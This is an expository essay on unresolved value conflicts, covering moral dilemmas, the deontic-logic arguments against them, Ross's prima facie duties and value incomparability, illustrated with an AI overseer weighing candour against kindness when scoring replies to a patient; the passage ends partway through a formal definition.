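# Leaving value conflicts unresolved: moral uncertainty, moral parliaments, value pluralism and genuine dilemmas

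## What an unresolved value conflict is

An agent, which may be a person, a committee or an institution, faces a value conflict when two of its values or principles favour incompatible actions. Many value conflicts have an answer the agent can find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* opens with one from Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus defines justice as speaking the truth and paying one's debts, and Socrates replies with the case of a borrowed weapon whose owner is no longer in his right mind. Repaying debts matters, but returning the weapon would be wrong. A conflict is unresolved when the agent's values, together with everything it knows about the case, do not settle what to do. The usual example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and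 Hard Choices* that better information would not have resolved his conflict. He could have known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, and still have found neither option better.

Philosophers and decision theorists have argued for decades about what an agent in that position may do. The question now matters in practice because people's value judgments shape the behaviour of AI systems. An overseer is the person, group or institution whose judgments decide whether an AI system's output is good. The best-known arrangement is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how human annotators evaluate a model's outputs, and developers then train a scoring function on those evaluations and use it to adjust the model. Overseers can still face value conflicts when they have written principles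 to follow. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators and AI systems to judges, who must apply broad rules to situations the rules' writers may not have foreseen and balance competing principles.

According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), overseers need help when a system acts faster than a person can review it or works outside the reviewer's expertise. Scalable oversight is the collective name for methods that help an overseer judge work that is too difficult or too plentiful to check unaided. In debate, for instance, two instances of a powerful model argue a question before a weaker judge, which can be either a human or a model that people already trust (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). Recursive reward modelling stacks learned evaluators on top of one another, with human judgment at the end of the chain. These methods are still mostly confined to research, and *Comprehension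 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Human judgment can also be unreliable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors. A reviewer's approval does not show that work on such tasks is correct.

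Without a trustworthy set of correct answers, one can still test whether the overseer's judgments fit with one another, which is called a consistency check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the method to AI models, using questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the two forecasts break that rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the check alone does not reveal which. The method works even where no human could mark the answers. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% after a rotation or reflection of the board that made no difference to the game. Consistency checks also work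 on people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used about the simplest one, showing people the same pair of kidney patients on several occasions and asking each time who should get the kidney.

Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists, even though it is unknown. That assumption is harmless for chess and football, but their tests also cover bail decisions, where people disagree about the right answer in many cases. Even so, the tests found a fault in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, which sometimes became more willing to grant bail after crimes were added to the suspect's record. It is hard to think of a defensible view of bail that would support this. A check can therefore be useful without a single right answer, provided that every defensible answer obeys the rule being checked. The difficulty begins when defensible answers don't all obey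 the same rule.

### Two answers to a patient

Suppose that an overseer is comparing draft answers to a seriously ill patient who has asked what to expect. It marks each draft out of 10 for candour and for kindness. Draft A sets out the prognosis with figures and little else, and gets 9 for candour and 3 for kindness. Draft B is gentle and rather vague, and gets 5 and 8. The overseer cares about both qualities. Pressed on how much, it will only say that candour deserves a weight *w* somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, with the remaining 1 − *w* going to kindness. The totals are then:

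A: 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*

B: 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

A wins only if *w* exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56, and that threshold lies inside the range.

| Weight on candour | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 5/9 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Choosing B because it wins at the midpoint, 0.5, or because it wins over roughly 64% of the range, would add a value judgment that the overseer has not made. The overseer never named 0.5 as its weight, and it never claimed that the weights in the range were equally likely or that likelihood was relevant.

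The range does settle some comparisons. A draft C with 4 for candour and 7 for kindness totals 7 − 3*w*, one point below B at every weight. An overseer that ranked C above B would be wrong by its own standards, and a consistency check would rightly catch the mistake. An overseer can therefore leave A and B unranked and still be quite strict about other comparisons.

The range has two interpretations, and the arithmetic is the same for both. The overseer may think that candour has a correct weight but not know what it is, or it may think that several weights are permissible and no single one is correct. Wang insists on the difference, because a group of ethicists could agree with full certainty that several weightings are permissible, and the choice between two options would still be open. Wang borrows from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz the picture of a jury inside one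 head, with a juror for each permissible ranking. In the patient's case, the jurors who give candour a weight above 5/9 favour A and those who give it a lower weight favour B. A minority of philosophers hold that such choices are always hard because of ignorance. Wang disagrees with them but does not try to refute them, and the example works on either view, since the overseer has to deal with the patient in both cases.

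### Revising, suspending judgment, or keeping both

The overseer can revise its view by thinking harder about what patients are owed, settling on a weight of 0.6, and ranking A first by 6.6 to 6.2. Philosophy has a well-developed account of such revision, which John Rawls introduced in 1971 as reflective equilibrium. As *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) summarizes it, one goes back and forth between principles and judgments about cases, changing them to remove inconsistencies, until nothing more needs to change. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a broader version that also takes account of background theories, from psychology for example, and in which even a strong intuition may have to be revised. *Forced revision* is giving up or changing one of the clashing judgments so that the set becomes consistent. The demand for consistency forces the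 change, whether or not the overseer has learned anything new about candour or kindness. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* connects coherence with greater accuracy and truthfulness, which is a good reason to want coherence wherever there is a truth to be accurate about.

The overseer can also suspend judgment, giving no verdict and perhaps passing the drafts to someone else. This does little harm if A and B are items in a test set, but more if a patient is waiting, because saying nothing to the patient is neither candid nor kind. Wang raises the same difficulty about AI agents that hand hard choices back to people. A self-driving car might face many such choices, and if it returned control to the driver each time, it would be useless and probably dangerous.

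Or it can keep both values and act anyway, for example by sending B without concluding that B was the better answer or that candour deserves a weight below 5/9. The philosopher Isaac Levi built a general theory of decision around this possibility. Levi (1986) argued that agents often have to choose before they have balanced their values, contrary to the common assumption that an agent's values always yield a single ranking, and that a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal. A and B are both natural candidates for admissibility because each comes out best at some weight in the range, whereas draft C comes out best at none.

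The patient gets B whether the overseer revised its weights or kept its range. But if the next patient's case is similar, an overseer that has moved to a weight of 0.4 has a reason to favour the gentler draft again, whereas one that kept its range starts with the question still open. Wang draws nearly the same distinction between picking, which means ending up with an option while still having no preference, and resolving a hard choice, which means coming to have a preference through deliberation. Picking by coin toss is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but most people would think it an odd way for Sartre's student to decide.

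### Five things called inconsistency

The sensible course depends on what, if anything, has gone wrong. People use "inconsistent" for at least five different conditions, and a remedy for one can do damage when applied to another.

Contradictory beliefs are the clearest case. Suppose that while reading draft A, the overseer believes a treatment helps one patient in ten, and while reading draft B, believes it helps one in three. The two figures cannot both be true, so the overseer should find out which is false and drop it.

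Conflicting obligations need not be a contradiction of the same sort, though they can look like one. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at the gym at seven, when the two places are far apart. The facts, not logic, prevent her from keeping both promises, since she could have kept both if one appointment had been at seven and the other at ten. Beirlaen takes this analysis from a 1965 paper by Bernard Williams, who distinguished such conflicts from the case of a man who thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also that he ought to go foxhunting. That man could not meet both obligations in any possible world. Mary has to choose which promise to keep, but finding out the truth will not cancel the other, since a promise is not a belief that could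 turn out false.

A preference gap is an agent's lack of any preference between two options, where a small improvement to one does not create a preference. The overseer has a preference gap between A and B. If a rewrite raises A's kindness score from 3 to 3.5, A beats B when *w* exceeds 9/17, or about 0.53. That threshold is still inside the range, so the overseer still has no preference. If the overseer had thought A and B exactly equal, the extra half point would have made A preferable. The overseer has no false judgment to remove, and instead needs a way to choose without a complete ranking.

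A preference cycle is a problem of too many preferences. Suppose the overseer prefers draft X to draft Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Whichever draft it sends, it would rather have sent another. An overseer with a gap between A and B can send either without preferring the other. A cycle, unlike a gap alone, therefore gives the overseer a reason to reconsider at least one of the preferences involved.

Answers can also vary by chance. The overseer might change its answer because it is tired or because the drafts come up in a different order. Keswani and colleagues followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions and found that, on average, they changed their answer to the same kidney case around 6–20% of the time. Some of those changes may come from people thinking again, which deserves respect. For changes that are only noise, it makes sense to ask more often, or under better conditions,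 and average the answers. But averaging the overseer's range of weights would be a mistake, because it would produce the 0.5 that the overseer declined to endorse.

These conditions are much easier to separate in theory than in a record of choices. If an overseer picks A on Monday and B on Thursday, it may have a gap and be picking freely, it may have changed its mind, or it may have been tired. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds another possibility, that people with no opinion on a question form a judgment on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In the kidney study, people were least consistent on the cases with the most trade-offs between the patients, which is also where one would expect real conflicts of value.

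### Exploitation and paralysis

There are two objections to keeping both values and acting. One is that the agent can be exploited. It may accept a series of trades, each acceptable when it comes up, and end up paying for something it could have kept for free, which decision theorists call a money pump. An overseer with no preference between A and B might exchange A for B, and later exchange B for a slightly less candid version of A. It would then hold a draft plainly worse than the one it started with, although no single exchange went against its preferences.

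The other objection is that leaving a conflict unresolved causes paralysis. Beirlaen remarks that someone commanded both to close the door and not to close it would not know how to act. An overseer may be in much the same position if its concern for candour counts against B and its concern for kindness counts against A, while the patient still needs an answer.

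## Whether clashing obligations show that one is mistaken

Both objections rest on the assumption that an agent can coherently hold two clashing values, which many philosophers would not accept. On their view, if someone concludes that they ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, at least one conclusion is false, and the sensible course is to find out which. Defenders of genuine moral dilemmas hold that both conclusions can be true. In a moral dilemma in this sense, an agent ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Socrates' example of the borrowed weapon is not a dilemma, because the duty to prevent harm plainly overrides the duty to return the weapon.

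Sartre's student is a better candidate. His brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him and fight forces he regarded as evil. But his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sartre described him as torn between devotion to one person, whom he could certainly help, and a much larger cause to which he might contribute very little. People who doubt that there are dilemmas can say that one duty overrode the other but the student could not tell which. They might even hope for a ranking of principles that he could have used to find out. The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that no such ranking is believable. Preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a trivial promise, but keeping an important promise can matter more than preventing a mild harm.

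Ranking principles doesn't help when a principle conflicts with itself, because a principle cannot override itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which one of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Her reasons to protect each child come from the same principle and seem equally strong. Greenspan (1983) recounts a similar case from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, in which a doctor has two patients equally in need and can save only one. Greenspan reads Marcus as denying that the doctor is merely uncertain about which patient to save, and agrees with her.

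How much the dispute matters depends on what "wrong" means. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for cases in which whatever the agent does is an appropriate ground for blame or guilt. The less we take "wrong" to imply that blame or guilt is appropriate, he says, the less it matters whether there are dilemmas. Few people would blame the doctor, and one could consistently say that he fails in a duty to the patient he leaves but has done nothing to feel guilty about.

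### Two ways to derive a contradiction

"I ought to do A" and "I ought to do B" do not contradict each other, even if the speaker cannot do both. The negation of "I ought to do A" is "It is not the case that I ought to do A", which the student never said. An opponent of dilemmas needs extra principles to derive a contradiction, and there are two well-known ways to do this.

One derivation relies on "ought implies can", the principle that an agent has an obligation to do something only if the agent is able to do it. It also relies on what Williams named the agglomeration principle: if you ought to do A and you ought to do B, you ought to do A and B. Applied to the student, it runs:

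1. He ought to join the Free French.
2. He ought to stay with his mother.
3. He cannot do both.
4. So, from 1 and 2 by agglomeration, he ought to join *and* stay.
5. But, from 3 by "ought implies can", it is not the case that he ought to join and stay.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so at least one of the two principles is false, or lines 1 to 3 are never all true together.

The other derivation replaces both of those principles. It starts from deontic consistency, the principle that no act is both obligatory and forbidden (O*A* implies not-O(not-*A*), where O means "ought"). It also assumes that if you ought to do B, and doing B makes C unavoidable, then you ought to do C.

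1. The student ought to join the Free French.
2. He ought to stay with his mother.
3. He cannot do both, so if he stays, he does not join.
4. So, from 2 and 3 by the principle about consequences, he ought *not* to join.
5. But, from 1 by deontic consistency, it is not the case that he ought not to join.

Philosophers have argued far more about the derivation from agglomeration, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this one harder to reject because its principles look more like truths about the meaning of "ought". Deontic consistency follows from the claims that whatever is obligatory is permissible and that an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden, both of which almost sound like definitions.

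### Which premise to give up

Williams gave up agglomeration. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), reprinted in *Problems of the Self*, he points out that many ways of recommending an action do not agglomerate. It may be prudent to do A and prudent to do B, but not prudent to do both. Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams admits that "ought" might behave differently and doesn't claim to have conclusively disproved agglomeration. I think his better point is about what someone in the student's position actually thinks.

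A person in such a conflict believes that he ought to do each thing, but not that he ought to do both together, just as he can do each but not both.

Beirlaen defends Williams's picture of moral conflict but thinks it too crude to reject agglomeration in every case. If I ought to feed the cat and ought to lock the door, and I have time for both, I surely ought to do both. Beirlaen therefore lets two obligations combine only when the agent can fulfil them together. This condition preserves ordinary reasoning and blocks line 4 in the student's case. An opponent may suspect that it was added only to allow for dilemmas, but examples like Tom's give some reason, independent of dilemmas, to doubt agglomeration.

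The logician E. J. Lemmon accepted dilemmas and rejected "ought implies can". In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) defends a version of that principle as a conceptual necessity. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons to potential actions, and potential actions to what the agent has the ability and opportunity to do. If he is right, Lemmon's response fails. Williams's response is still available, because the student is able to do each of the things he ought to do.

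Lemmon has a second problem, which is that giving up "ought implies can" does not block the derivation from deontic consistency. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, notes that Lemmon accepted the principle about consequences, so he could block the derivation only by rejecting deontic consistency. Yet Lemmon himself remarked that a logic of obligation without deontic consistency contains little besides truisms and paradoxes. Williams is better placed, since he doubted the principle about consequences. He also thought that it hid the source of the conflict. Agamemnon ought to further the Greek expedition and ought not to kill his daughter, and these obligations, like Mary's two promises, clash only because of the circumstances. The Good Samaritan paradox is a separate problem for the principle. A nurse ought to treat a robbery victim, and nobody can treat a robbery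 victim unless there has been a robbery, so a principle of this kind seems to make the robbery obligatory too.

McConnell and Earl Conee keep the principles and deny that there are dilemmas. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, sets out Conee's 1989 argument. Conee argues that an act is obligatory only if morality cannot be satisfied without it, which means that the agent performs it in all the morally best lives still open to them. Two incompatible acts cannot both occur in all of those lives, so they cannot both be obligatory.

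Vallentyne replies that the argument assumes a comparative standard, on which the best available option is always permissible. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong whatever the alternatives will say that sometimes no option is permissible. He imagines a club whose rules absolutely prohibit promise-breaking. A member who makes two conflicting promises will violate the rules whatever she does, but the rules are still coherent. Whether morality resembles the club's rules is a moral question that we can't settle by logic alone.

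The same point weakens the appeal to deontic consistency. Vallentyne distinguishes a strong sense of "obligatory", in which the act is permissible and no alternative is, from a weak sense, in which no alternative is permissible and the act itself may also be wrong. Two incompatible acts can't both be obligatory in the strong sense, but they can in the weak sense whenever every option is wrong. For weak obligations, deontic consistency means that either doing an act or not doing it must be permissible. Believers in dilemmas deny this, so the derivation gives them no new reason to change their minds.

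### Ross's middle way

Ross tried to respect both sides of a conflict without admitting dilemmas. He held that a promise creates a *prima facie* duty, which is a real moral claim that other claims can outweigh. What the agent ought to do all things considered depends on all the claims together. In McConnell's example, a driver who has promised to meet a friend for lunch comes across an accident victim. The duty to help outweighs the promise, though the promise still counts. Ross can accept lines 1 and 2 of the derivations as statements of *prima facie* duty without contradiction. The derivations need both lines to state what the student ought to do all things considered, and Ross would say that at most one such statement is true.

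Two equal claims seem to be a problem for this account, since neither outweighs the other. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, answers that the agent then has a single obligation, to satisfy one claim or the other. The doctor ought to save one of his patients, and he does his duty whichever he saves. That he ought to save one or the other does not imply that he ought to save the first, or that he ought to save the second, so neither derivation can begin. People already reason this way about charity. Someone who can afford only one donation does not fail morally by giving to just one of several deserving charities.

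The either-or answer is harder to accept in Sophie's case, where each option means condemning a child. It may still be correct, but few people would say that she simply did her duty. Lisa Tessman's distinction between negotiable and non-negotiable requirements helps to explain why. Some other good can make up for breaching a negotiable requirement, but breaching a non-negotiable one causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can offset. If two non-negotiable requirements can conflict, as Tessman argues, weighing them as Ross proposes does not remove the dilemma. Alan Donagan drew the opposite conclusion about absolute rules, holding that each contains unstated conditions that account for its apparent exceptions.

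Williams also questioned how Ross could hold that a driver who misses the lunch should make it up to the friend. He could not see how an outweighed claim could still have any influence. A fairly good answer is that what the driver ought to do at noon is a different question from what he owes his friend at two o'clock, and a promise outweighed on the first can be decisive on the second. Fives (2024) raises a similar problem for Williams himself, arguing that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

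### Regret after acting for the best

Regret matters to Williams because he thinks that conflicting obligations resemble conflicting desires more than conflicting beliefs. Suppose a man believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and also that this person is a Conservative. When he learns that no Conservative became a minister then, at least one of the beliefs tends to weaken, and he stops holding whichever one he decides is false. But discovering that he cannot satisfy both of two desires need not weaken either, and the one he gives up may return as regret. An obligation can persist in much the same way. Williams writes that Agamemnon lies awake "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty". Similarly, a person who breaks a promise while acting for the best may regret it and try to make amends without thinking that he chose wrongly.

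Defenders of dilemmas base an argument on such feelings, which philosophers call moral residue. Whether the student joins the Free French or stays at home, he will feel guilt or remorse, and the feeling will be appropriate. It is appropriate only if he has done wrong, so he does wrong either way.

McConnell replies that the feeling may be regret, which is appropriate whenever something good is lost or something bad happens. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic, to save his life, may bitterly regret the pain and rightly think she did nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel remorse would assume the conclusion, because remorse involves believing that one has done wrong. Guilt is not a reliable sign of wrongdoing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a boy when the boy's sled slides under his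 car. Bill could not have seen him coming and was not at fault, yet most people would understand his guilt and find it strange if he felt none.

Williams anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that causing pain might distress someone apart from any moral opinion, though he thought it artificial to separate the two. But he argued that regret over a broken promise must come through a moral thought. That seems right, but the thought can be "I owed her that, and she didn't get it" rather than "I did wrong," and Ross could accept the former. Moral residue therefore doesn't prove that there are dilemmas, though it counts against the idea that resolving a conflict always means discovering that one of the obligations was an illusion.

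McConnell also argues from what people do in hard cases. The student asked for advice, which suggests that he thought there was one thing he ought to do and wanted to know what it was. An adviser who believed in dilemmas could only tell him that he ought to do each, which he already knew. If he later wondered whether he had chosen rightly, the adviser could tell him at once that he had not. McConnell considers the reply that asking still makes sense, because nobody can be sure whether an apparent dilemma is genuine. He answers that defenders of dilemmas would then have no known examples and would have to accept them on faith. But he asks for too much certainty. A person can have good grounds for thinking a conflict insoluble and still ask a friend, in case they have missed something. The doctor's grounds are particularly good, because the patients in the example have no relevant differences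 for a friend to notice.

### Rules that clash only in some circumstances

In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that rules can clash without being inconsistent. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. Williams's man who opposes all blood sports and thinks that he ought to go foxhunting fails this test. The doctor's rule passes, because there could be a world in which no doctor ever has two emergencies at once.

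A defence lawyer's duties also pass Marcus's test. She must keep her client's confidences and, on one account of her duty of candour, tell the court if the client commits perjury. In a world without perjury, she could always do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath. Passing the test also doesn't show that her duties are the right ones, since a cruel or pointless code can pass it. But the test does show that a clash in the actual world is not enough to prove a code inconsistent.

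Marcus thought that accepting dilemmas gives people a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer arise. If a hospital with one doctor on duty keeps getting two emergencies at once, it has a reason to employ a second doctor. Williams likewise says that people may learn from a conflict to avoid such situations, and that this lesson makes sense only if both obligations really applied. He rules out indifference as a way to avoid conflict. A person whose desires clash can try to want less, but someone who admits that the lawyer's client and the court both have moral claims on her cannot consistently recommend that she become indifferent to one of them.

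### When a clash is evidence of error

R. M. Hare gives the clearest argument that an agent whose principles conflict must modify at least one of them. Williams agreed that this is true in some cases, when a person learns that a principle was too simple. But he objected that if it were true of every conflict, the agent could regret only having come to the situation with unsuitable principles. It would also mean that an agent who made a choice and stuck to it could never face a conflict in a similar situation again. Yet a doctor who has chosen between two equally needy patients has not learned a principle that will make the next such choice easy.

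McConnell and Conee reject dilemmas, but their position does not require Hare's kind of revision. If the student concludes that, all things considered, he ought to join and he ought to stay, they will say he must be mistaken. But he can't infer from the clash which conclusion is false, or that he was wrong to value his mother's welfare or the defeat of Germany, since one duty may override the other in his circumstances. If the two duties are evenly matched, his mistake on Brink's account is to think that he must fulfil each when he need fulfil only one.

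Ross also holds that when two final verdicts are incompatible, at least one must be false. He thinks two conflicting *prima facie* duties can both be real, though, and that their conflict is no evidence against either. Candour and kindness can both count in deciding what to tell a patient, even if only one message can be sent. Lemmon, Williams and Marcus go further and allow that both final verdicts may be true. On their views the clash alone is not evidence of error, though someone may still find that they have a false belief about the facts, or a principle that they could not follow in any possible world.

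## Plural values and choice without a complete ranking

Ross's list of *prima facie* duties treats several kinds of moral claim as basic. Value pluralism extends this idea to values in general, holding that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern debate to Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", where he suggested that different kinds of liberty may clash because they are absolute values with no common measure. Thomas Nagel's "The Fragmentation of Value" (1979) lists five sources of value: obligations to particular people, general rights, utility, perfectionist ends such as scientific discovery, and commitment to one's own projects. Nagel doubted that any system could rank these in general, but thought a person with good judgment could still decide many particular cases well. Joseph Raz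 made the stronger claim in 1986 that some pairs of valuable options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Raz's claim does not follow from Berlin's. The philosopher James Griffin listed five things people mean by "incommensurable", with pluralism and incomparability as separate items. Another item, trumping, shows that plural values can still be comparable. One value trumps another if any amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. An overseer for whom candour trumps kindness, with kindness breaking ties, believes in two basic values and can still rank every pair of drafts. An overseer that gives candour a fixed weight of 0.6 can also rank every pair.

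Incomparable options can also occur within a single value. Andersson and Herlitz give the example of health, where it is hard to say whether deafness or muteness is the greater loss. Well-being is similar if it includes both how long and how well people live. Someone who cares only about well-being may therefore face options they cannot rank, and a pluralist may be able to rank every option they face.

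Raz based a direct argument for incomparability on personal relationships. He thought that part of being a good spouse or friend is refusing even to consider exchanging the other person's company for money, and that this refusal includes a belief that the two cannot be compared. This describes many people's attitude well, but a person might instead refuse because they rank companionship above any sum of money. The more influential argument for incomparability starts from small improvements.

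### A small improvement that settles nothing

Adding half a point of kindness to draft A did not make the overseer prefer it to B. Suppose the overseer also corrects a figure, and the new version, A-plus, scores 9.5 for candour and 3.5 for kindness. Its total is 3.5 + 6*w*, half a point above A at every weight. Philosophers call such a version a sweetening of A. But A-plus beats B only if *w* exceeds 0.5, so A-plus and B are still unranked.

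The small-improvement argument generalizes from cases like this:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A-plus is better than A.
3. A-plus is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

Andersson and Herlitz give the example of choosing between a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul. Many people would find neither better, even if the flight to Reykjavik came with a nicer meal. Raz used the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. From this pattern he drew a test for incomparability. Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and there could be a third option that is better than one but not the other.

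A large enough improvement to A does settle the comparison. A version with 9 for candour and 6.5 for kindness beats B at every weight in the range. Someone can therefore pass Raz's test and still care a good deal about the difference between A and B, and have a clear view once that difference is big enough.

In the patient's case, the gap follows from the range of weights the overseer stated. The argument is harder to make when an overseer reports only its verdicts on pairs of drafts, because someone else must then infer whether the overseer has a gap. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) identifies exactly which assumptions that inference needs and distinguishes three versions of the argument.

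The familiar version of the argument against equality slightly improves one option. It relies on the assumption that if one option is better than a second, and the second is equal to a third, the first is better than the third. Another version makes one option slightly worse, for example by adding a small error to a copy of A. It assumes that any option equal to A is better than anything worse than A. If B is not better than the worse copy, then B and A are not equal. The third version makes a neutral change. For example, a music lover has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She enjoys the first and second Dylan concerts equally, but prefers the second to the opera because of one song. This version relies on the assumption that if X equals Y and Y equals Z, X equals Z.

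All three assumptions are parts of transitivity, and someone who would rather keep completeness can give up transitivity instead. Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An overseer could be indifferent between A and B, indifferent between A-plus and B, and still prefer A-plus to A. Its preferences would be complete and contain no cycle of strict preferences, and from any menu of these drafts it could pick one at least as good as all the others. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the small-improvement argument does not by itself establish that a ranking is incomplete.

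They are right about the logic, but the complete ranking is odd because the overseer judges A as good as B, and B as good as A-plus, yet A-plus better than A. This breaks a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which is weaker than transitivity. It requires that if a chain of "at least as good as" judgments leads from X to Y, then Y is not strictly better than X. An overseer that meets this condition and accepts lines 1 to 3 must have a gap somewhere among the three drafts, though we cannot always tell where from the condition alone. Van Hees and colleagues conclude, slightly surprisingly, that these cases may be a problem for rational choice only if the agent's ranking is complete.

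### Incomparability, parity, vagueness and ignorance

Philosophers who accept that the overseer cannot rank A and B disagree about why. Raz took the simplest view, that no relation of relative value holds between them. Both drafts can still have value and be open to criticism. A-plus is still better than A, and B is still better than many other drafts.

Ruth Chang agrees with Raz that neither draft is better and that they are not equal, but she thinks they are comparable. In her view they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her argument starts with a poet and a novelist of about the same standing. If the novelist is made slightly worse in one respect, and the change is repeated many times, the result is a novelist so bad that the poet is plainly better, which means the two are comparable. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot turn a comparable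 pair into an incomparable one. Since only a series of such changes separates the bad novelist from the original one, the poet must be comparable with the original novelist too.

The drafts can illustrate such a chain if A's kindness stays at 3 and its candour falls from 9 in steps of a tenth. At 7.2, A still beats B at the top of the range of weights, by 5.94 to 5.9, so the drafts are unranked. At 7.1, A scores only 5.87 there, and B is better at every weight. A tenth of a point therefore determines whether the pair is ranked. This is not mysterious, because only the result at the overseer's most extreme weight has changed. Chang could accept this and say that the unranked drafts are on a par. But the example makes it harder to insist that a small step could not end comparability, and several philosophers have questioned that part of her argument.

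Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity in a way that suits the overseer's range. One option is better than another if reason requires an agent to prefer it, and two options are on a par if an agent may prefer either. On that account, if A and B are on a par, one reasonable overseer could settle on a weight of 0.4 and another on 0.65 without either making a mistake.

John Broome, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, argues that the whole phenomenon is vagueness. He compares "better than" with "redder than". In a series of colours running from pure red through purple to a bluish purple, some are definitely redder than a particular reddish orange, some definitely are not, and those in between are borderline cases. One can sharpen a vague word by giving it an exact boundary, usually in many different ways, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable sharpening.

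Suppose each weight in the overseer's range is a sharpening of "better overall", meaning one way of making the phrase precise. Then "A is better than B" is true at some weights and false at others. But at every weight, A is better than B, worse than B, or equally good. So one of these three relations definitely holds, though no particular one definitely does. Raz and Chang both deny that one of the three has to hold. On Broome's view, lines 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are not definitely true.

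Broome once supported this with the collapsing principle. If it is definitely false that A is better than B, but not definitely false that B is better than A, then B is definitely better. The principle leaves no room for options that definitely stand in none of the usual relations. He now concedes that it has exceptions. In Luke Elson's counterexample, a traveller cares only whether a country is large. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so it is definitely false that Ireland is the better destination, but not definitely false that France is. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

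Broome puts more weight on the fact that these comparisons come in degrees. In the case of Sartre's student, the safer the crossing to Britain, the stronger the claim that leaving is better, even among the versions where nobody can rank leaving against staying. Vagueness explains this easily, because the claim becomes true on more sharpenings, or ways of making "better" precise. If the claim were simply false in all of those versions, it is less clear what would be increasing. Broome calls the point inconclusive. It also doesn't separate his view from Rabinowicz's, because on both views improving A to A-plus adds to the weights that favour it over B, whether those weights are sharpenings of a vague word or permissible opinions.

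On the last reading, a complete ranking exists but the overseer does not know it. Andersson and Herlitz associate this view with Donald Regan. Suppose the correct weight on candour is 0.52. Then B (6.44) is better than A (6.12), and A-plus (6.62) is better than B. The small improvement did change which option is better, but the overseer could not tell. If so, lines 1 and 3 are false, and people accept them because they mistake "I can't tell that it's better" for "it isn't better".

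Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* explains Levi's names for the two interpretations of a range like the overseer's. The range is imprecise if the overseer is committed to an exact weight but has not fully identified it, and indeterminate if the overseer has no such commitment. The ignorance reading, which makes the range imprecise, is very hard to refute because one can always suppose that nobody could discover the correct weight. But its supporters need to explain what makes 0.52 correct.

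The four readings often have the same implications for a single choice, but they can differ over a sequence of choices. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the standard money-pump argument for transitive preferences fails if preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate.

### Many rankings in place of one

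The overseer can describe its position exactly without settling which reading is right. Instead of one ranking it keeps a set of them, one for each weight it has not ruled out. Write V(X, *w*) for the total score of draft X at weight *w*. Then:

- X is at least as good as Y if V(X, *w*) ≥ V(Y, *w*) at every admissible weight.
- The overseer prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y and Y is not at least as good as X.
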